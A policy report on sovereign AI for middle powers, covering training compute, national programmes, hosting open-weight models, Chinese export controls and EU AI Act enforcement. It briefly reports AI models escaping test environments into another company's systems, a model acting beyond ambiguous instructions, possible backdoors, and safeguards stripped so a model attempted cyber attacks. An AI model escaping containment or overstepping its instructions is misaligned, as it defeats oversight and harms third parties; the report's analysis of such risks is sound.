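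Figures that Anthropic has since released are consistent with this. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan also said that public estimates had typically been too high and that recent gains had come mainly from better algorithms. The training figures are surprisingly low. Outsiders usually estimate that GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and fivefold growth each year for three years would bring that to 2.5 × 10^27.

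Several middle powers could carry out a training run of 10^26 operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-managed run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 100,000 H100s, the minimum for one of the larger European gigafactories, would finish the run in about a month. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, it would cost between $140 million and $210 million.

The statement covers only "most" models, however. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) said that Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the models whose loss worried governments in June, could still have used more compute. A count of the operations that produced one model also normally leaves out the experiments that showed which methods work. Anthropic's compute bill of almost $40 billion a year suggests that much of the expense lies outside the final runs, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps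 the most important resource" for AI research.

One training run, then, costs a latecomer less than most people thought, but repeating it at the frontier every year does not. A new laboratory would need researchers who already know the methods, or enough compute to rediscover them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects progress to speed up as AI does more of this research, even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That would favour the companies with the strongest internal models, which a coalition could not obtain by hiring researchers.

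Kaplan's statement also weakens definitions that rely on compute. Schwab and colleagues, for example, set the threshold for a frontier developer at 10^26 operations, based on outside estimates. If those estimates are too high and many leading models fall below the threshold, it separates Anthropic from Mistral less clearly. The two companies' models may still differ greatly in ability, but compute alone no longer shows it. A better definition would also include results on demanding tests.

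McCandlish made the same point about regulation. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. McCandlish said the rules did not cover the incident because they relied on a compute threshold of 10^26 alone. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June, although it expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of most competitors'. BackslashN is more pessimistic, concluding that international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters may miss dangerous models trained on smaller clusters.

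### What national programmes have produced

| Programme | Money | Compute | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10bn of public money, with at least €20bn sought from investors | Up to seven sites | None, since the tender opened on 30 July 2026 |
| United Arab Emirates | About $148bn for AI at home and abroad since early 2024 | A planned 5-gigawatt campus | The open-weight Falcon family |
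| Saudi Arabia (HUMAIN) | Over $100bn planned | A target of 2,200 megawatts | Arabic-language models |
| Japan (Noetra) | Investment from 44 companies and organisations | About 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips planned | Models for robots, in development |
| South Korea | Public grants and company money, with no total disclosed for A.X K1 | Up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for A.X K1 | Four notable models in the first half of 2026 |
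| India (IndiaAI Mission) | About $1.14bn | Several public computing programmes | Sarvam and Param2 |

These sums are hard to compare because, as CNAS notes about its own totals, governments announce plans, budgets and completed spending in much the same way. The Emirati figure also includes investments abroad, which may earn money and goodwill without producing an Emirati model.

The European programme has shrunk as its plans have become more definite. In February 2025 the EU announced that it aimed to raise €20 billion for gigafactories, as part of a €200 billion AI investment drive. The tender of July 2026 offers at most half of that €20 billion in EU and national money. If seven sites shared €30 billion of public and private funds equally, each would have about $5 billion, roughly the price of one cluster of 100,000 older chips. Together they might hold 700,000 H100-equivalents, less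 than half the capacity of Colossus 2. The essay on the OECD's site had forecast five gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 chips, by 2027. Once the sites open, somebody will still have to assemble a team and train a model on them.

South Korea has achieved the most with modest resources. Its science ministry runs a competition among groups of companies, and a group led by SK Telecom published the weights of its model, A.X K1, under a licence that lets anyone use them commercially. The model has 519 billion weights, of which 33 billion are active for each token (a small piece of text). SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion tokens in about 73 days. That took about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of 10^26, by the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token. This stage of training would have cost about $8 million at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, even if all 1,536 chips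 had run throughout.

According to the Korean ministry, Epoch AI's list of notable models included eight from South Korea in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Eight is a large number for a country of South Korea's size, but a listed model is not necessarily at the frontier. Brookings judges that the Korean models are not on par with the best American and Chinese ones.

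India has more sovereign AI projects than any other country, eleven by CNAS's count. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, offer a simple formula for why money alone may not give such a country control over its models:

M = 1 − e^(−a·x) + θ·D·C, up to a maximum of 1

M is the country's control over its models, x is what it spends on them directly, and a measures how well it turns that money into ability. D and C are its strength in data and computing power, each between 0 and 1, and θ sets how much they reinforce each other. Because D and C multiply, a country with many chips but little usable data gains almost nothing from the last term. The formula organises a judgement and doesn't measure anything, but it fits the concern raised in the paper that India is buying chips and training models without a plan for who controls updates and corrections after release.

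The Canadian and German deal is only a few months old, and it is between two companies, so it isn't a national programme in the same sense. It may give both firms more customers and staff. But outside estimates put Cohere below 10^26 operations before the deal, and smaller developers do not gain a large cluster just by combining.

Across all countries, CNAS finds that models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3 from China's Moonshot AI. Weaker models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than one of Meta's open-weight models. Their usefulness justifies a modest budget, but it does not show that a middle power can build a substitute for Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

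### Foreign parts in sovereign systems

CNAS had counted 184 sovereign AI projects by June 2026. More than three-fifths disclosed a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all projects, involved an American company. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a national data centre mostly moves a country's dependence from one American product to another.

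Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud, which CNAS lists at $3.54 billion, runs in the emirate on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. The American company Oracle provides and operates it. Government data stays in Abu Dhabi, which may be what the buyer mainly wanted, but the American government has legal power over both Oracle and Nvidia.

*Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) reports that Stanford HAI researchers found the same pattern in commercial products, where offerings from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI often "repackage dependence". The customer gains control over where the system runs and which country's law governs it, but the underlying technology stays foreign. This criticism applies most to governments that buy a finished "sovereign" service, and less to A.X K1, which needed American chips for training but whose weights any Korean ministry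 can now keep.

The share of projects in the CNAS index with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 per cent since the index was first published in April, and is about half among projects new in 2026. Some of the projects with no disclosed partner may still have foreign suppliers, and most new projects are data centres, which outside China can hardly do without American technology. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment, and countries outside the ten largest spenders rarely have totals above a few hundred million dollars.

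Supporters of building frontier models can defend partial control without claiming full independence. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes sovereignty as a spectrum and calls the middle "managed interdependence". A country might train its own models and operate its own data centre while still importing chips. This is a reasonable aim, but it gives up some of the independence that building was meant to provide, because a chip embargo could still stop the country from training its next model.

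### Whether governments would share a laboratory

A joint laboratory solves the problem of scale, but agreeing on one is hard because each government would like the others to pay and the main site to be on its own soil. Brookings describes this happening within the EU, where member states compete over who hosts the computers, whose company leads, who pays and who gets the jobs. Changes to the EU's long-term budget need unanimous approval, and lawyers would probably contest any new common borrowing for AI.

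Free-riding is also a bigger problem with models than with aircraft. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, so if the laboratory published them, a country that had contributed nothing could use them as freely as the largest contributor. If the laboratory gave them only to members, countries would still have a reason to join, but the weights would have to be protected in a dozen or more countries, any of which could leak them.

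Some members of a coalition might do better alone. The UAE secured its supply of advanced chips by dealing directly with Washington, and it might lose that supply by joining a rival project. The Stanford memo predicts that the American government would use such bilateral deals to break up a coalition it dislikes. Those deals would tempt the richest and best-connected countries most, and losing those countries would hurt the coalition most.

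Two of the replies are fairly strong. The coalition could start with a few countries that already cooperate, and European governments already buy supercomputers together through EuroHPC JU. The coalition could also give the model only to contributors and have members promise in advance to buy the products built on it, as Brookings suggests, so that a country that stayed out would lose sales.

Members of a joint project could also keep their own computers and train a model across several sites, which would avoid some of the disputes over where to build. France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol are working on methods that would let each centre keep its data at home. But these methods are at the research stage, and the largest training runs still depend on very fast connections between chips that sit close together.

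Speed is the hardest problem for a joint laboratory to fix. CERN and Airbus had years to settle their disputes because particle accelerators and airliners change slowly. If a joint AI laboratory spent two years negotiating its voting rules, the leaders' training compute would grow 25-fold in that time at current rates. The laboratory would need a director who could buy chips and hire staff without asking every member, but governments that pay tens of billions rarely give anyone that freedom.

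### How Washington might respond

Brookings expects the US government to put pressure on a coalition even if it is presented carefully. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms on which cloud companies serve foreign customers, restrict imports of semiconductors, or use defence ties to discourage countries from joining.

A draft State Department letter that Reuters reported on in August would tell countries that membership of the American-led Pax Silica group is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Its immediate target is an AI organisation that China launched in July, but the draft doesn't name China, so its wording could also cover a laboratory in Europe. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

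Coalition members could stockpile chips to get through a short dispute, but the stockpile would lose value quickly. At the present rate of improvement, chips released three years later would offer about 3.3 times as much performance per dollar. Members could also point out that American companies need Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory. Brookings advises against making this a threat, because it would provoke the confrontation the coalition wants to avoid. The Stanford memo adds that such leverage may work only once, since the other side would look for new suppliers.

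Another option is to make the project acceptable to Washington. CNAS argues that no country will accept full dependence on American AI, so the United States should help partners build their own capability with American technology. A coalition that spent tens of billions of dollars on Nvidia chips would be a valuable customer. It would pose little threat to American developers while its models stayed a year or more behind. If it caught up, it would compete with them but still need American licences for its next chips.

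## The case for running open-weight models on national infrastructure

A government can have its own copy of a model without training it. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, and any ministry that downloaded a copy can keep using it whatever Moonshot or the Chinese or US government later decides. An order could stop Moonshot from distributing Kimi K3, but would not delete a copy already stored in a government data centre in Nairobi or Lima.

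National hosting also keeps officials' requests inside the country. If the operator is domestic too, only domestic courts and agencies can demand them, but an American company running the site would still be subject to the CLOUD Act.

It is also far cheaper than building. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a national system for running models at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A joint laboratory might spend about $29 billion on final training runs alone in three years. They report that analysts increasingly separate "training sovereignty" from "inference sovereignty". Most of the announced money goes into training, although most of the economic value and nearly all the legal exposure lie in inference. Their table of what a state without frontier developers can realistically attain, from August 2026, has four rows:

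| Form of sovereignty | What the state has | Rough cost | Danger it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Domestic computers that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign state withdraws a model |
| Data and governance | Control of training and operational data, and legal power to audit systems | Modest, mainly legal and institutional | Foreigners can see sensitive data |
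| National models | Open-weight models adapted to national languages and priority fields | Single-digit millions of dollars per model | The market neglects local needs |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent tests, and people who can run and adapt systems | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The state cannot judge or absorb what it gets |

The costs are the two researchers' own order-of-magnitude estimates, suitable for planning but not as price quotes. Within five years, spending on testers and engineers could match spending on computers, and the staff spending is easier for a finance ministry to cut.

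### From download to working service

A government first needs a lawful copy of the model. DeepSeek published its V4 models in April 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. Other developers attach conditions, so a government's lawyers should read the licence and file it with the weights. Engineers should also save the software that runs the model, and compare the files' digital fingerprints with those the developer published to check that nobody has tampered with the download. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves rather than rely on a hosting company, because a host can close its service as easily as a developer can.

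The government then needs chips and a building with enough power and cooling for them. It may also need an American export licence, as buyers in Singapore and Brazil now do, so a government that wants a fallback has to buy the chips before it needs them.

Staff are harder to find than chips in many countries. A small service needs security specialists, engineers who can spread one model across dozens of chips, and people who know the ministries' work well enough to recognize a bad answer even when it is fluent. A government could hire a domestic company for much of this, but it should keep enough expertise of its own to replace that company.

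Before officials use the model, the security team should run it on an isolated network and record everything it tries to do. Moonshot warns in its release notes for Kimi K3 that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and recommends setting explicit limits. For AI agents in general, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend narrow credentials, separated networks, permissions that staff can revoke, and enough monitoring for the organisation itself to spot a runaway process.

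Adapting the model to a national language usually means fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples. A justice ministry might use several thousand court documents with translations that its own lawyers have checked. Fine-tuning can damage abilities the model already had, so the team has to repeat its earlier tests.

Finally, the ministry needs a rehearsed way to switch from the closed model to the stored one. Applications should send their requests through a common gateway so that engineers can redirect them all in one place. The ministry also needs a working version of its instructions for each model, a set of real tasks with known good answers, and a named official who can order the switch. It could send one request in twenty to the fallback all year and run a full drill every few months. A ministry that had practised this before Anthropic switched off its models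 in June would have kept its service with some loss of quality, instead of having to find out that evening which applications broke.

### The hardware for Kimi K3

Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 linked AI chips. The weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits each, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has about 13 terabytes of fast memory, so the weights fit easily. The remaining memory holds the working data for each open request, which grows large when officials submit long documents. Spreading the calculations across many chips also lets the system answer quickly.

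SemiAnalysis estimates that such a rack costs about $3.9 million. It draws roughly 130 kilowatts, or about 170 with cooling. The number of people it can serve depends on the software and the length of their requests. If it produces 36,000 tokens a second in total and each official waiting for an answer receives 40 a second, it can serve 900 people at once. If one official in twenty is waiting at the busiest moment, one rack is enough for a staff of 18,000.

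| Government with 100,000 officials | Amount |
|---|---|
| Racks to meet peak demand | 6 |
| Racks with a full duplicate at a second site | 12 |
| Cost of the racks | About $47 million |
| Power, including cooling | About 2 megawatts |
| Electricity for a year at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour | About $2.7 million |

Buildings, networks, spare parts and staff could easily double the initial bill. The total would still be within Woodward and Rogoyski's range. Two megawatts is less than half of what Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws, so most countries could supply the electricity. But the estimate assumes that people only type questions and read answers. If one official in ten also kept an AI agent working all day, the agents would need twice as much capacity as people's questions.

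Many governments wouldn't need a model as large as Kimi K3 for most of their work. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and fits on a single H100 chip. A ministry could use the smaller model for routine translation and keep Kimi K3 for the hardest tasks.

Anyone may download Kimi K3, but few organisations own a rack that can run it, so most users will reach the model through specialised cloud companies. A government that does the same will depend on its cloud host instead of Anthropic.

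### Keeping several suppliers

National hosting works best as part of a wider arrangement. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, plus an open-weight fallback hosted at home. A tax office might use an American closed model for software, a Chinese open-weight model for translation and a domestic model for confidential letters, and test each as a substitute for the others. Similarly, in a June 2026 memorandum, the US president told national security bodies to use commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

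Brookings argues that because near-frontier Chinese models cost so little to obtain, middle powers have less reason to spend heavily on building another general-purpose model themselves. It recommends that they use American, Chinese or other open-weight models wherever they can adapt them cheaply and securely.

ORF Middle East, part of an Indian think tank, thinks governments should worry less about which model they choose than about whether they can switch away from it. It argues that open-weight models do not have to match frontier models because they are already good enough for most business tasks, so buyers will choose on price. DeepSeek charged about a seventh as much for V4 as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.7. The disadvantage of using a weaker model depends on the task, and it may be large for defending networks.

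Using several suppliers adds work, because each extra model needs its own contract, its own set of instructions and a new round of tests after each update. A small ministry may do better with one main model and one fallback that it practises switching to than with four nominally available models that it doesn't practise switching between.

### Who uses Chinese models

Most governments that follow this strategy will end up using Chinese weights. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from a research institute at the Bank of Finland, counted four Chinese models among the five best open-weight models in August 2026. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), written for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many models through one account, the Chinese share of weekly use rose from under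 2 per cent in October 2024 to over 45 per cent in April 2026, according to ORF Middle East. That figure is weak evidence about governments, because it reflects what developers like to try, and some of the most popular Chinese models were free at the time.

Public projects outside China are more modest than these numbers suggest. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, built a recent version of its model for Southeast Asian languages on Qwen. Singapore's government had no direct access to Anthropic's Mythos in May 2026, and a minister told parliament not to assume early access to every frontier model. Such projects can also carry diplomatic risk. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system with Huawei chips and a DeepSeek model, and her office withdrew her remarks about Huawei the next day.

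In Africa, the Ugandan non-profit Sunbird AI used Qwen as the base for Sunflower, a model for the country's many languages. The best-known public project in Latin America, Latam-GPT, is led by a Chilean research centre and uses weights from the American company Meta. These teams added languages that the foreign developers had neglected, as in the third row of Woodward and Rogoyski's table. Their projects are evidence that such adaptation is affordable, but not that any of these governments could move its daily work to a stored model overnight.

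China also courts governments directly. In July 2026, it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined both this organization and the American-led Pax Silica group, but a draft State Department letter would forbid membership in both. If Washington sends the letter, governments that have joined both will find it harder to keep their American and Chinese options open, even if their engineers can switch models in an hour.

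### What Beijing controls

The Chinese government can influence whether other governments get the next version of a Chinese model. Chinese developers publish weights partly to win users, and they hope to earn money from cloud and support services, as BOFIT explains. They could stop publishing weights if that no longer pays. The Chinese state also has power over AI developers, even some that have moved abroad. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had already moved its headquarters to Singapore.

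Chinese officials had worried about the spread of open models for some time. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a non-binding safety framework from September 2025 was partly a response to this concern. In May 2026 a group of legal scholars recommended three levels of control (Quartz, 2026). Routine open-source software would need only registration, intermediate tools would need a security review, and developers would keep the most powerful systems inside China or not release them at all.

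By early July, China's Commerce Ministry was talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted a power like the one Washington had used over Mythos. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) says the talks covered both open and closed models.

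President Xi Jinping then called for openness in a speech on 17 July, and some observers thought this settled the question. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagreed, because Xi's next point was about security and control. Chinese policy routinely insists on both openness and control, and Webster concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them.

It came closer to a decision on 16 October, when the ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls. A spokesman explained to the state news agency how the rules would apply, in an interview that 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, reported:

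| How a foreign government would get a model with restricted technology | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that a developer has already published | Outside the controls |
| A new open release | Automatic licence, normally as soon as the developer files |
| A Chinese company installs the model on the government's own servers | Needs an export licence |
| A Chinese company runs it on its own cloud abroad | May get an automatic licence |
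| Use through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| A light version that runs on a local device | Outside the controls |

The Chinese draft would control transfers of the technology but not the use of services, which is nearly the reverse of the American order of June 2026 that stopped foreigners from using a service. The draft would therefore affect national hosting most. A ministry would need a Chinese licence to have Alibaba install one of its closed models in a national data centre, but not to use the same model over the internet.

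The draft is mild on open releases, except for models with strong cyber abilities. It would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, the ability network defenders want most. The ministry could withhold automatic approval from a model that was very good at finding flaws, or decide that it contained the banned technology. Governments can probably count on more good general-purpose models from China, but an open-weight equivalent of Mythos 5 is much less likely.

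Developers have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement and must do so until the final list takes effect, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The public consultation closed on 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registrations by 22 October, for both open release and licensing abroad. In *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, Stan (2026) quotes an account linked to state television that promised companies business "as usual".

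These first registrations went smoothly, but the ministry now learns of releases beforehand and can object to them. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, concluded that Beijing was making clear that it could cut off the supply, but was not doing so. The draft also promises easier exports to members of China's new AI organisation, so a government's access to future Chinese models may come to depend partly on its diplomacy, as its access to American models does.

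### The American dispute over Chinese models

The US government could also interfere with the supply of Chinese weights. In July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, it was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, linked the concern about Chinese models to their growing use overseas.

American companies disagreed about open-weight models. On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to the Commerce Secretary and the White House science adviser on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. It wanted safeguards to depend on a model's capabilities, users and deployment, not on whether its weights were public. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that a few closed models create single points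 of failure. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign, and Axios reported that they were making the contrary case to officials that week. Every party had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to those models.

In its letter, the association accepted stricter rules in government and critical infrastructure for a model that a company under an adversary's jurisdiction controls or operates remotely. It saw no reason for those rules when an American company runs published weights on its own machines and the foreign developer has no continuing control, remote access or view of the data. Foreign governments can use the same distinction to treat a Chinese chatbot on a ministry's phones as a security problem and Kimi K3 on an isolated government server as mainly a testing problem.

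The US government had imposed no general ban by early August. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the government's unpublished framework for frontier models explicitly does not restrict open models after release. The framework relies on developers wanting the government's goodwill, and Moonshot has little reason to seek it.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects softer pressure instead. He thinks officials will tighten purchasing rules, press the cloud companies that host open models, and keep raising doubts about the models' safety. This pressure is easier to apply because the leading open models are also the leading Chinese ones, so officials can describe the same product as both dangerous and a result of espionage. ORF Middle East expects countries that adopt Chinese models widely to face scrutiny, as in the American campaign against Huawei's telephone networks.

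An American ban on Kimi K3 could stop American cloud companies from hosting the model and American websites from distributing it, but it would not remove the model from a foreign government's servers. Washington could also make chip licences conditional on not running it. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a dependent state's closed models and its open fallback might then both be subject to the same jurisdiction. They conclude that governments should keep lawfully obtained weights and the means to run them. That protects against most of these measures, but a condition on the next chip licence would still force a government to choose between the model and new chips.

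### Risks inside imported weights

Chinese law requires AI services to follow the state's rules on political content, and developers often train their models to comply. Such a model may refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings or repeat the official position on Taiwan. This hardly affects a summary of tax rulings, but it matters in a school or a foreign ministry. Fine-tuning can remove much of this behaviour. The American company Perplexity did this with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 and published the resulting model. Refusals are easy to find and correct, but a slant in how a model summarises a border dispute is harder to notice, so a foreign ministry should compare the model's answers with those of models from other countries.

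Hidden flaws are a more serious worry. ORF Middle East notes that developers of open-weight models usually keep their training data and methods secret, so a licence to use the weights does not rule out bias or a backdoor (harmful behaviour that only a particular input triggers). No existing test can prove a large model free of backdoors. Isolating a model prevents it from sending files abroad, but does not help if it writes subtly insecure code that officials then install elsewhere. A government can have another supplier's model review the code, and keep the Chinese model away from the most sensitive systems. A closed American model could also contain a backdoor, in weights that its customers never see.

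Anyone who holds a model's weights can train away its safeguards. When British and American testers examined Kimi K3 in July, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks. A ministry can put its own filters around the copy it runs, but it has no control over criminals' copies, which exist whether or not the ministry uses the model. The danger is therefore a much better argument against publishing the weights of very capable models than against running weights that are already public.

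It also threatens the future supply of open models. Leicht notes that the filters that persuaded American officials to let Fable 5 return cannot protect an open model, because users can remove them. He wants supporters of open models to fund research on separating dangerous abilities from general ones, so that developers could publish models that users cannot easily retrain for attacks. If that research fails, the American and Chinese governments will both have a strong security reason to stop the release of the next generation of open models.

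## The case for binding foreign developers by law

A government that downloads an open-weight model or subscribes to a closed one has to take it as the developer made it. Supporters of regulation want to change what developers make. Governments in Brussels and Seoul cannot license a laboratory in San Francisco, but they can forbid it to sell a model in their markets until the model meets certain conditions. Governments already do this with other imports. An airliner built in Seattle needs a European certificate before European airlines may fly it, and European inspectors visit Indian factories that make medicines for European patients.

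The case for regulating models as well as their users is that training determines some of the dangers a model poses. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. A model's ability to produce them depends on its training data and safety tuning, but people can produce them wherever the model is available. Police in a dependent state can arrest someone who does so but cannot remove the ability from the model.

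Unlike AISI's early access, a legal duty also doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill. International agreement is an unlikely substitute. Schwab and colleagues report that Chatham House thinks meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

The most ambitious claim is that EU law can make models safer in other countries too. The EU has about 450 million people, and few developers would want to give up selling to them. If making a separate European version costs more than making every version meet European rules, the developer will sell the compliant model everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". A ministry in Peru would then get a safer model even if Peru had passed no law of its own.

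### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025) explains that the European Commission, the EU's executive, counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations.

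Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also classify models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. South Korea's A.X K1, at about 2 × 10^24 operations, would fall between the two thresholds.

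| Type of model | What the developer owes |
|---|---|
| General-purpose | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| General-purpose, with open weights and a free licence | Only the copyright policy and the summary |
| Systemic risk, open or closed | All the general duties, plus model tests, work to assess and reduce systemic risks, reports of serious incidents, and protection against theft and hacking |

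These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models on sale by then have until August 2027. EUbusiness notes that a developer must notify the Commission's AI Office "without delay", and within two weeks at the latest, of a model that will count as a systemic risk.

The Act states these duties briefly, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 gives the details. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers who follow it examine four dangers: loss of human control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test the model against that limit, and send the AI Office a report. After a serious incident, they have between two and 15 days to make a first report,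 depending on the harm.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developers.

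### What the Commission can do to a developer

The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, while national authorities handle most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

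The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific advisers. The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) make this power very broad. Evaluators can ask for access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, and for the same level of access as the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

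Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. But if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that a developer has broken the Act, it can keep the model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

American law could obstruct the most intrusive of these requests. The US Commerce Department could refuse a licence to send the weights to Brussels, and an order like the one issued in June 2026 would also stop European evaluators from examining the model at the company's offices. A developer forced to choose between a European fine and American criminal penalties would probably obey the American order.

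Withdrawal has a different drawback, because it would take the model away from European hospitals and ministries, much as the American order did. The Commission can credibly threaten withdrawal when other models are about as good, but it would hesitate if its own network defenders relied on the model.

### What the July 2026 amendment changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law best known for delaying the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those rules, which concern particular uses of AI, now begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

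The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes only the paragraph on codes of practice in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The chapter's dates, thresholds and duties stay the same. The Commission still has to assess whether a code covers the Act's duties, but it can no longer give a code general legal force by a formal decision. According to the preamble, a code does not create a presumption of conformity. A developer can use the Code to show how it complies, but the Commission may still find that the developer broke the law.

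Elsewhere the amendment strengthened the AI Office. With some exceptions, such as systems for law enforcement, the office is now the only supervisor of AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model. For those systems, it can inspect premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Such requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI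 powers*, 2026).

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, says the office also asked developers of the most advanced models about their systemic-risk duties. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, which relays a press report, describes security questions sent to selected developers and separate copyright questions sent to the larger group.

The Commission's tone became tougher after AI agents broke out of developers' tests during the summer. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could restrict, withdraw or "even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October the 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office held a special meeting on loss of control (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). Five days later Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating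 OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin (2026, *AI must remain under human direction*).

By early December the Commission had announced no fines or withdrawals. Four months is too short to judge a regulator by its fines, but staffing is a reason for doubt. The figure in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety* dates from before the enforcement powers began and amounts to little more than one safety specialist for each company that received a request. The July amendment promises the office "adequate resources" without naming a sum.

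### Models that are not on the EU market

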